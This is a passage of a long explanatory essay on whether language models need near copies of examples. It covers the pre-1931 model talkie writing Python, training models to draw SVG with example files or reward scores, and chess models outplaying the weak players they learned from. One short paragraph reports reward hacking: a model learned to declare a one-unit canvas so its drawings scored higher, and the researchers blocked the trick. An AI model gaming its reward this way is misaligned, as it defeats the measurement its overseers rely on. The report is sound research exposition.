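At least one sizeable language model has trained on a corpus without code. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Such models are called vintage models. Talkie trained only on text, so nothing it does can come from having seen photographs.

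For comparison, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" using the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained it on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages that includes some code. They tested both kinds of model on Python, not SVG.

### Close to no exposure at all

The lowest degree of exposure in the table was a corpus with nothing in the SVG format, but Talkie's exposure is lower still. A model trained on millions of JavaScript programs but no SVG has still learned that brackets must close and that a name can stand for a number. Talkie had no code to learn this from, because its corpus is older than programming languages, markup languages and the digital computer.

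A model trained without code still has a little exposure to similar text, because algebra, chess notation and knitting patterns all train it to handle strict notation. Its training data may also include Ada Lovelace's notes of 1843, which set out a calculation step by step for a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage never finished. To reduce this exposure further, researchers would have to remove all formal notation, and the model would probably lose its ability to do arithmetic too.

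A model trained on no code can't write Python without help. Only by convention does `def` begin a Python function or `cx` give the horizontal position of a circle's centre in SVG, and a model can't work out such conventions from general knowledge. Even a brilliant engineer in 1930 couldn't have written a line of Python without seeing some first. A test of such a model therefore has to include examples in the prompt.

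### A hundred tries at each problem

Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, the same programming test that had ended up in some of the training sets built from The Stack. Each problem gives the opening of a function and a description in English, and the model writes the rest. The grader runs the code to check that it works. Before each problem, the prompt showed several randomly chosen Python functions. The model's weights don't change during the test, so it can learn about Python only from the prompt.

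Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and one success was enough. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

Suppose that a model gets any given line of Python right 10% of the time, and that the lines are independent.

| Length of program | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 line | 10% | Over 99.9% |
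| 2 lines | 1% | 63% |
| 3 lines | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 lines | 0.01% | 1% |

This scoring measures whether the model can produce a right answer at all, not whether it does so reliably. It suits a faint ability, since a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would usually score zero if it had only one attempt, but it also gives full credit for a lucky guess. Even this generous scoring barely raises a weak model's score once a program runs to several lines.

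The vintage models did far worse than their modern twins, though they improved slowly but steadily with more training computation. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to example programs. Levine and colleagues write that the models' programming ability has a long way to go before it is notable. The modern models were not strong programmers either, since the results chart goes up to only 25%.

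The vintage models were handicapped by transcription errors as well as by the lack of code. Text from before 1931 has to come from scans, and the software that reads scans makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on the software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. These errors should also have lowered scores on basic tests of language and numeracy, but talkie did about as well as its twin on those, so most of the gap in coding probably comes from the lack of code.

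### One minus sign

The most interesting success was a problem about a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. In the example that Levine and colleagues show, the prompt included the encoder, a function that applies this formula to each character `ch` of the text and joins the results:

```
chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

In this code, `ord` turns a character into its number, from 97 for *a* to 122 for *z*, and `chr` turns a number back into a character. `%` gives the remainder after a division, which here brings letters near the end of the alphabet back round to the beginning. To encode an *x*, number 120, the program calculates 120 + 5 − 97 = 28. The remainder after dividing by 26 is 2, and 2 + 97 = 99, which is *c*.

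The model had to write the decoder. Its answer repeated the encoder's code with the first plus changed to a minus:

```
chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

For *c*, this gives 99 − 5 − 97 = −3. Python counts the remainder of −3 as 23, and 23 + 97 = 120, which is *x* again. (The model was a little fortunate in its language. In JavaScript the remainder would be −3, and the *c* would turn into a `^`.)

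Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The encoder's calculation has three plus or minus signs, and changing either of the other two gives a wrong answer, which supports their reading. The model could also have learned the idea from prose. Old puzzle books explain ciphers, arithmetic books teach that subtraction undoes addition, and the problem includes an English instruction that the function should return the decoded string.

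The other reading is that the model copied the encoder and made a lucky mistake. A completely random mistake would almost never be the right one, but mistakes in copying are rarely completely random, and a minus is a natural slip for a plus. Suppose a model copies the encoder unchanged 95% of the time, and otherwise flips one of the three signs with no idea which is best. Each attempt then has a chance of 0.05/3, or about 1.7%, of being right. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

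1 − (1 − 0.05/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81%.

So a model with no understanding of decoding could easily have solved this problem. Levine and colleagues also chose this example because it was a success.

The failed attempts, which the paper doesn't show, would help to decide between the two readings. If 60 of the 100 answers had the minus in the right place, luck would be a poor explanation. Another check would be to keep the same encoder and ask for a function that encodes the string a second time, which should keep the plus. A model that understood the task would change the sign only for decoding, while one that flipped signs blindly would do so equally often in both tasks.

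The model may have been partly copying and partly composing. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes how models move from copying the closest example in the prompt to composing their own answers. A model partway through that change might copy most of the time and still slightly favour the minus when the description mentions decoding. The published answer is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

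### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

The training data contained no near copy of the decoder, but the prompt contained one that differed by a single character. The near-copy claim is about training data, so this answer contradicts it, at least for code. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the model still needed something to copy and only received it later. That reply is weaker for a program that adds two inputs, unless one of the random examples happened to do something similar.

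Examples in a prompt usually help less than examples in training, even with modern models. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested such models on programming languages almost absent from their training data, such as MoonBit. Fine-tuned Qwen models did better than the same models with examples in the prompt, and further pretraining on code files and documentation helped even more. These models had already learned other programming languages, so they had much more to build on than talkie.

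Talkie can also learn from code if it gets enough of it. *talkie-1930-coder*, published by ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes fine-tuning the base model on 100,000 records of an AI agent working on software problems. Over five runs, the fine-tuned model solved an average of 20 of 446 tasks (4.48%) from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The modern twin, with the same fine-tuning, solved 5.75%, or about 26 tasks.

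The vintage model's results ranged from 16 to 23 tasks, and the twin had only three runs, so the difference could be chance. Both scores are also very low, which leaves little room for a large gap. Still, a model that began with no code came close to one trained on the modern web. Talkie's poor results on HumanEval therefore seem to come more from a lack of examples than from an inability to learn from them. Without training examples in Python, vintage models could write a little of it, but they could not do most of what their twins could.

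### Text from after 1930

All this assumes that the training data contained no code. Levine and colleagues' own results show that their description of vintage models as "contamination-free by construction" is too strong. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes.

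Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured this leakage by asking talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff. The base model gave correct information about 0.3% of them, and never with the correct year as well. But it gave correct information about only 8.8% of events from before the cutoff, so testing it would have missed most of whatever had leaked. The chat version is a better test because it gave correct information about 53.3% of the earlier events. It did so for 0.9% of the later ones, or about nine events.

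Luo and colleagues also found leaks in TypewriterLM, their own model with a cutoff of 1913. They traced its knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series catalogued under its starting date, which was before 1913. A 1960s article about computers could enter a vintage corpus in the same way. Any program in it would be in a language such as Fortran, and would teach a model something about code but very little about Python, which appeared in 1991.

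The answers suggest that leakage made little difference. If a useful amount of Python had got into the training data, the vintage models should have managed at least a few longer programs that weren't adapted from examples. Leaked code would also have helped them, narrowing the gap between them and their twins. Levine and colleagues used two Claude models to help train talkie's chat version, but they describe the models in the Python test as trained on pre-1931 text.

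A test on SVG would need extra care to keep HTML, the language of web pages, out of the training data. HTML uses the same kind of tags as SVG, so any that remained could expose the model to the format. Luo and colleagues had to remove bits of HTML, as well as web addresses, from their historical texts.

### From Python to SVG

The only known attempt to get an SVG from talkie is a single prompt by Willison (2026), reported in a post also called *Introducing talkie*. When the model came out, he gave the chat version his usual request for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied in prose: "An SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle was generated in 1860." The rest of the reply described the bird on the saddle, with its long bill pointing forward and its legs astride the handles, and stated that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback on the banks of the Rhine.

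The layout is partly right, so the model had some information about the scene. However, it lacked any information about the SVG format, and the prompt included no example. The chat version is also poor at following instructions. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that it had trouble even with fill-in-the-blank questions. The model's answer shows that a model can't guess a file format from its name, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model could draw after seeing a few SVG files.

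Other vintage models exist, though most are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese. None of them seems to have been tested on SVG drawing. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the existing talkie among the largest vintage models.

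Any conclusion about drawing is therefore an inference from Python. SVG is easier in that a wheel one unit too far to the left still looks like a wheel, whereas a program with one wrong sign fails. But even a simple picture needs several shapes that fit together, which makes SVG harder. A vintage model given the rear wheel of the eight-line bicycle might well produce the front one, since it would only have to change `cx` from 50 to 150. The whole drawing, however, has six shapes. If the model placed each correctly 10% of the time, it would get all six right once in a million attempts, so 100 attempts would almost certainly all fail.

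The experiment would be easy to run, because the model is free to download and the prompt would need only a few drawings as short as the bicycle, such as a house, a flower and a boat. Bicycles were common long before 1931, so talkie's corpus must contain many descriptions of them. If talkie drew a recognisable bicycle from those descriptions and the three unrelated drawings, that would be strong evidence against the *parts claim*.

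## Training a model to draw with example files and with scores for the picture

A vintage model would have to learn SVG from a few drawings in its prompt. Developers can give ordinary models much more help, either by fine-tuning them on finished SVG files or by using reinforcement learning to reward their better drawings. If a model could draw well only by copying good examples, rewarding it shouldn't improve its drawings, because a score contains no shapes or coordinates to copy.

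### Where the example files come from

Fine-tuning needs drawings paired with descriptions. Most SVG files on the web have no description, so researchers usually render them and have another model describe the images.

Xing and colleagues collected about 250,000 colourful drawings by human designers for their system LLM4SVG. They removed data that made no difference to the picture, such as invisible shapes and leftovers from drawing programs, which made up about half of a typical file. They then turned the drawings into 580,000 exercises. In 250,000, the model has to draw from a caption. In another 250,000, it is also shown a picture, and in the remaining 80,000, it has to explain an existing file.

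In *SVGen*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with about 500,000 icons from the website Iconfont, four fifths of them in a single colour. They rewrote every icon using only three commands, which move the pen, draw a line and draw a curve. For 65,745 of the examples, GPT-4o wrote out the design in two to six steps, such as drawing a red rectangle with a triangle on top to make an open envelope. They trained the model on simple icons first and complicated ones later.

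The finished collection has about a million pairs, twice as many as there were icons. Many single-colour icons must appear with more than one description, and Wang and colleagues made extra coloured icons by swapping paths and replacing colours. A recoloured icon is a near copy by the definition in the table of exposure. A good icon from a model fine-tuned on this collection is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model needed a near copy.

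Both groups report that their models draw better than general-purpose ones. Some of the researchers behind SVG-Stack later measured how much fine-tuning improved a single model. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, to write code that reproduces a picture, using 1.7 million pairs of pictures and SVG files. On 500 fairly complicated test drawings, its average pixel error was 23.10 before fine-tuning and 8.60 after.

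The error also fell by more than half on emoji, letters from fonts and icons from three other collections. The model had therefore learned more than how to reproduce particular training files, although popular emoji and icons are common on GitHub, so a few may have been in SVG-Stack. This task is easier than the pelican prompt in one respect, because the model is given the picture and doesn't need to know what a pelican looks like.

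Fine-tuning helped less with complicated drawings. The fine-tuned model often failed to keep a long file coherent, misplaced shapes or repeated the same code over and over. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the training method, which gives the model no feedback on the rendered picture.

General-purpose models also draw complicated subjects less well than simple ones. When the same researchers had a judge model score drawings from 0 to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.62 for icons, 4.30 for illustrations and 3.37 for scenes described in photograph captions. GPT-4o's scores fell more steeply, from 4.10 to 3.92 to 2.43.

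### Scoring pictures instead of supplying them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning without fine-tuning the model on SVG files first. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model receives a caption, such as "A cat sitting in front of a flat screen TV."
2. It writes several different answers, each with some reasoning followed by SVG code.
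3. A program tries to render each answer. If the code is invalid or the answer has the wrong layout, the score is zero. A file that contains text elements also scores zero, because the model could otherwise raise its score by writing the caption across the canvas.
4. An image encoder turns each remaining picture into a list of numbers, and a matching text encoder does the same for the caption. The more closely the two lists agree, the higher the score.
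5. The training algorithm compares the answers' scores with one another and adjusts the weights, so that the tokens in the better answers become more probable.

For step 4, Chen and colleagues used SigLIP, a pair of encoders that had learned to match images with text. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

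score = ½ × (cosine + 1)

The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the average for that caption:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a pelican riding a bicycle:

| Attempt (all scores invented) | Cosine | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a pelican on a bicycle | 0.12 | 0.56 | +0.66 |
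| B: a pelican beside a bicycle | 0.08 | 0.54 | +0.58 |
| C: a grey blob above two wheels | 0.04 | 0.52 | +0.49 |
| D: code that doesn't render | None | 0 | −1.73 |

The average score is 0.405 and the standard deviation is 0.234, so A's advantage is (0.56 − 0.405)/0.234 = 0.66. The update makes the tokens of A, B and C more probable and those of D less probable. Even the blob scores above average, because the broken file pulls the average down, so at this stage the model mainly learns to write code that renders.

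Once it can do that, the differences between pictures matter more. If D had been a valid but terrible drawing that scored 0.50, the average would be 0.53 and the standard deviation only 0.022. The advantages would then be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the blob would become less probable.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the algorithm doesn't identify whether the beak or the wheels raised the score. It also limits the size of each change. If the number 110 had a probability of 0.10 at some point in attempt A, a round of training gives no credit for raising it above 0.128. But well-placed wheels turn up more often in high-scoring attempts than in low-scoring ones, so over many rounds their coordinates become more probable.

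### From unrecognisable drawings to competitive ones

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, using about 95,000 captions, half for photographs and half for SVG illustrations. They tested it on prompts such as a handbag to the left of a wine glass, and had a vision model score the drawings out of 100. In another test, a vision model answered questions about what each picture showed.

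| Measure | Before | After | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right colours on the right objects | 7.1 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Right textures on the right objects | 1.7 | 46.0 | 82.4 |
| Objects in the right relation | 6.4 | 57.1 | 80.3 |
| Average for combining objects and properties | 8.8 | 60.8 | 84.8 |
| Questions about the picture answered correctly | 32.5% | 59.6% | 58.4% |

The small model narrowly beat Claude on the questions, but it was trained on captions from the same photograph collection as half of the test. Claude was slightly ahead on drawings of single objects. The increase from 8.8 to 60.8 is more impressive, although part of it may come from writing valid files more often.

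The final training method used no target SVG. The score depended only on the caption and the model's own picture. The illustrations' SVG files had supplied captions, but the model never trained on the code, and the scoring program didn't compare its drawings with them. (In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues did compare the drawings with reference pictures. The share of questions answered correctly hardly changed.)

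The researchers also trained a version using only captions of photographs. On a test of SVG objects, the vision model could answer 52.9% of the questions about this version's drawings, compared with 38.5% before training and 56.0% after training on the mixed captions. So training without any descriptions of SVG files produced about four fifths of the improvement that the mixed captions did.

After 30 rounds, the model drew a motorcycle as a brown rectangle with two circles, some loose lines and a small seat. After 900, the motorcycle had wheels with exactly centred hubs, a frame, handlebars, a headlight and a red tail light. There was still a gap in the drawing, because the code ended the body 152 units across and started the tail light at 156. The model still used the same basic shapes, such as rectangles, circles and lines, but it divided objects into more parts and placed them better.

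The model also started adding details that the prompts hadn't asked for. For a prompt about people at a table with a cake, it added sprinkles and marked them as optional in a code comment. For one about surfers, it drew waves and a beach. The pelican drawings have similar extras, such as a scarf or a basket of fish, which might look like evidence of copying. In this experiment, the model added more such details while training only on its own drawings. The ideas for them could still have come from pretraining, but a model can learn to add them more often without seeing more examples.

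### Separating the gain from examples and the gain from rewards

Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with example files, with rewards, and with both. To calculate the rewards, their program rendered the model's attempts and compared their pixels, edges and general appearance with those of the picture the model was supposed to reproduce.

| Training | Pixel error (lower is better) | Similarity of appearance (higher is better) |
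|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 23.10 | 78.00 |
| Example files only | 8.60 | 93.00 |
| Rewards only | 14.23 | 81.12 |
| Example files, then rewards | 4.42 | 96.12 |

Examples were more useful as a first step. They reduced the error by 14.50, compared with 8.87 for rewards alone, and the difference in similarity score was even larger. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the model trained only on rewards as a failure, because it didn't know SVG well enough to try useful combinations of shapes. But after fine-tuning on 1.7 million files, rewards roughly halved the remaining error, so the model learned something from its own attempts that it hadn't learned from the files.

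This was only partly a test without target SVGs. The reward stage didn't show the model any correct code, but one part of the reward compared the length of the model's file with the length of the original. The pictures also came from SVG-Stack, so the model may already have imitated some of the SVG files used to make them.

A second experiment was closer to the pelican prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, which can't process images, and trained it on 16,000 captions with no fine-tuning on SVG files. A vision model scored the rendered drawings. After training on photograph captions, the model's average score for new scenes rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.37. Its score for illustrations, a style that hadn't appeared in its training captions, rose from 3.63 to 3.95, still below Claude's 4.30.

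These marks may be too favourable, because the judge belonged to the same family of models as the one that provided the rewards. CLIP scores for the illustrations barely changed, which also makes the improvement less certain, although Rodriguez and colleagues consider CLIP poorly suited to this kind of drawing.

Rewards can also teach a model to cheat. In the picture-copying experiment, the model learned to declare a canvas only one unit wide. The program then shrank both the drawing and the original until almost no detail was left to compare, which raised the score. Rodriguez and colleagues stopped this by always rendering at the original size. The trick is hard to explain as imitation of a good drawing, since no good drawing would need it.

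Researchers have since refined the rewards. *RULER* (2026) describes a system that writes six criteria for each prompt and has a vision model check the drawing against them. The system in *IR4RL* (2026) scores unfinished drawings as well as the final picture. This worked better than scoring only the final picture, and better than repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own best attempts. Such fine-tuning is still imitation, although no person supplies the drawings.

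### What a score leaves out

These results count against the *near-copy claim*. Qwen-2.5-7B's drawings improved greatly during Chen and colleagues' experiment, even though its pretraining corpus stayed the same and nobody gave it any good SVGs. The claim can still be true only if the model had already stored near copies of good drawings and reinforcement learning taught it to retrieve them.

The *parts claim* is less affected. Qwen's pretraining corpus probably contained SVGs of cars, bicycles and most of the other everyday objects in the tests. Training on scores could have taught the model to use what it learned from those files.

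Examples of good pictures also contributed to the model's improvement, though indirectly. SigLIP had learned from a huge collection of images and captions, and it influenced which drawings the model produced. Chen and colleagues call this a form of "implicit distillation", in which a language model acquires some of a vision model's knowledge.

The model tended to choose plain `red` and `blue` when the researchers used CLIP to score its pictures, and muted shades such as `#948E8F`, a brownish grey, when they used SigLIP. The captions were the same, so the difference must have come from the encoders.

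An encoder receives a picture made of pixels and returns only a number, so it gives the model no SVG code. Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment with captions used at most 1,000 × 32 × 16 = 512,000 scores. If each score was accurate to one part in 1,000, it carried about 10 bits of information, and all the scores together carried no more than 640 kilobytes. The 1.7 million files used for fine-tuning would take up roughly 12 gigabytes if their average length matched that of SVG-Stack.

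So little information couldn't contain a library of drawings, but it could be enough to bring out an ability the model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only 151 kilobytes to get strong performance from a pretrained model on some tasks. The model may therefore have been able to produce the better drawings all along.

### Whether the model could already do it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility for other tasks in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both many attempts at each problem. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the trained models often did better with one attempt but lost their lead when both had many.

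Suppose the original model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 60%. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4% chance of at least one success, which is almost the same as the trained model's chance. Training has made a correct answer much more likely on each attempt, but the original model could already find one.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In a separate, much longer training run, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers interpret as a modest improvement in reasoning.

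If Yue and colleagues' conclusion applied to drawing, Qwen would have been able to produce good pictures before reinforcement learning, but only rarely. Those pictures wouldn't necessarily be copies, because a pretrained model could produce one either by recalling a file or by working out the coordinates. Reinforcement learning would make good pictures more likely in either case.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses a proof that a common family of reward-based training methods can't make progress if the original model never gives a correct answer. If all four attempts score zero, none is better than average, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

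Learning from scores is easier with drawing, because a picture can be partly right. In the invented example, the blob scores 0.52 and the pelican beside the bicycle scores 0.54. A model that had drawn only blobs could learn to make more bird-like blobs, then birds, then birds in the right place, without needing any of its early attempts to be good.

Chen and colleagues tested how many attempts an early version of their model would need to match later ones. For each caption, they took the highest score among a growing number of attempts. The gap shrank, but the later versions stayed ahead. Extending the trend, they estimated that the early version would need between a million and 100 million attempts to catch up. They put the corresponding range in Yue and colleagues' work at 100 to 1,000 attempts.

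That is a large difference, but the estimate is shaky. The measured curves stop at a few hundred attempts at most, so most of the estimate is extrapolated. The early version had already had 30 rounds of training. The researchers also measured quality with SigLIP, the same encoder that had provided the rewards, so the later models had been trained to score well on this test. The result suggests that rewards did more than make common drawings slightly more common, but it doesn't show that the better drawings were impossible before.

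### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion from Yue and colleagues in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. The title refers to using the result of one operation as the input to another. For example, a model might be able to reverse a word and to add an *s*, but not to do one after the other. In their experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to combine operations they could already perform, which can itself be a new skill.

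A model that can draw a bird and a bicycle separately still has to combine those skills to draw a pelican whose feet reach the pedals. The experiments on combining skills use problems with definite answers, though, so they apply to drawing only by analogy.

Several studies support Yuan and colleagues:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining other numbers. The models went on to solve larger problems and to use arrangements of operations that hadn't appeared in training.
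- In *Composition-RL* (2026), practising two-part problems helped with three-part ones. Average accuracy on three-part problems was 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 40.3% when it had practised only single problems.

Other studies found that reinforcement learning did not reliably teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained this way often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two skills together. In an experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve a chain of problems, using each result in the next. If fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts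 with Yuan and colleagues' results.

So a model may sometimes need a few worked examples of combining things. They needn't show the particular combination, since the two-part chains weren't solutions to the longer problems. For a drawing model, the equivalent might be SVGs of people on horses or dogs in cars, which would help it learn to put any rider on any vehicle. Ordinary training corpora probably contain plenty of those.

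*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Chen and colleagues' drawings show a similar imbalance. The version trained only on photograph captions, which usually describe whole scenes, did almost as well on single objects as the version trained only on illustration captions (52.9% against 56.3%) and much better on scenes (66.4% against 44.0%). The captions also differed in style, which may explain part of this result.

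*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tries to reconcile these findings by considering how hard the tasks are for the original model. For reinforcement learning to add new abilities in its controlled experiments, pretraining had to have covered the task only lightly, and the practice problems had to be just beyond what the model could reliably do. On familiar tasks, the original model matched the trained one when given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On tasks that were much too hard, training didn't help.

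The type of task may also matter. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models that can look up information while they work. The trained model's lead grew as both models got more attempts, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the general question as debated.

Drawing seems to meet both conditions, at least for some models. Pretraining usually covers SVG only lightly. Qwen-2.5-7B's first drawings were very poor, but they were good enough for the scores to guide its training. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried the same approach on a smaller Qwen3 model, it didn't help, apparently because the model had learned too little SVG for its attempts to be useful.

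## Chess models that play better than the games they learned from

Rewards can make a model better than its examples because the scores carry information that the examples lack. A model that only imitates gets no scores, so it seems that it could do no better than the best work in its training data. Chess is a good test of this because players on chess websites have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the games of weak players and measured how well the models played.

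### Learning from weak players

The models, called ChessFormers, have only 50 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained them on games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. The average player is rated around 1500. By the usual formula, someone rated 500 above an opponent should take about 95% of the points in their games. The training text gave only the moves and the result, in notation such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`, without the players' ratings, the rules or any picture of the board.

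Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable levels. The model limited to players rated below 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one limited to players below 1300 reached about 1500. The model limited to players below 1500 did no better than its players. The first two models exceeded their rating limits only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model mostly choose its most probable moves.

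The effect wasn't entirely new. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess models built to match the moves of people at a chosen level. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, write that the version trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500. This observation prompted their experiment.

However, a rating measures average play. A 1000-rated player sometimes plays an excellent game, and Lichess has so many games that some of these must have been in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can consistently outplay everyone it learned from, but not that it can play better than every game it learned from.

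### What temperature does

A model produces a raw score *z* for every token it could write next. As *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) explains, the software divides these scores by the temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities that the model learned. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose that a model has three options:

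| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

At 0.001, the lowest temperature in the chess experiment, the model would practically always choose A.

ChessFormer writes moves one character at a time, so picking the most probable character at each step doesn't always produce the most popular move. If 40% of players open with `e4`, 35% with `Nf3` and 25% with `Nc3`, the most common move is `e4`. But 60% of the moves begin with `N`, so the model writes `N` first and ends up playing `Nf3`.

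### Why a crowd can beat its members

Different players make different mistakes, and a model trained on all their games learns the mixture. At a temperature of 1, it plays as if it picked a random player to choose each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model playing this way can't beat the best player if every player is equally likely to have supplied any given training example, because its expected result is then the average of the players' results.

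At a low temperature, the model plays the move that most players favour, much like a majority vote. If three players each choose the right move over a wrong one 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single player. With 11 players the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

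This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) also describes List and Goodin's extension to choices with more than two options, in which voters can be wrong most of the time as long as the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Suppose 30% of players find the best move in a position and the other 70% split evenly among ten other moves, so that each wrong move gets 7%. A model that had learned these proportions would choose the best move every time at a low temperature.

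Zhang and colleagues prove that even a model that learns from a single player can outplay that player, if the player usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random, because the random moves are rarely the same.

They also looked for signs of this mechanism in 100 games played by the model trained only on games by players rated below 1000. Compared with a temperature of 1, the lowest temperature improved the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions, as we'd expect if the vote mainly prevented blunders. The model still chose Stockfish's top move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%, so it had not become an expert.

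### When most players make the same mistake

The three-player example assumed that each player was right 60% of the time and that their mistakes were independent. If all three instead understood the same 60% of positions and made the same mistakes in the other 40%, their majority would be right 60% of the time, no more often than each player alone.

A low temperature can even make a model play worse. If 55% of players fall into a trap, a model that has learned this will fall into it 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature near zero.

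Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of varied mistakes held back the third model. They think a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. They compared the moves people made in about 3,000 common positions for each rating limit, and found less variety as the limit rose. This fits their explanation, but three models are too few to establish it, and most middlegame positions occur too rarely to measure.

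A model this small might also be unable to play much better than 1500, whatever its training data, though later work makes that less likely. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the ChessFormers and another model of the same size on grandmasters' games. The other model had originally trained on games without a rating limit, and its fine-tuned versions were much stronger.

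Voting also has drawbacks. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that a weighted vote between language models can only return an answer that one of them gave. A good answer with few supporters also loses. Frisoni and colleagues argue that this is why chess models trained on everyone's games suppress rare but effective moves. If only 5% of players notice a brilliant sacrifice, a low-temperature model will almost never play it.

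To avoid this, they trained separate models on the games of ten grandmasters and combined the five strongest with a component that chose which to rely on at each move. The combined model did better against Stockfish than a model trained on all the grandmasters' games. But the separate models scored only about 0.6 points per game against Stockfish's lowest level, while the grandmasters they imitated had an average rating of 2,817. Surpassing weak players by imitating them is much easier than surpassing grandmasters that way.

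### Other ways to surpass the teachers

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the vote and two other ways a model might outperform its sources. They invented a world with about 54,500 facts about fictional people, places and things. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge, wrote paragraphs about it, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on those paragraphs.

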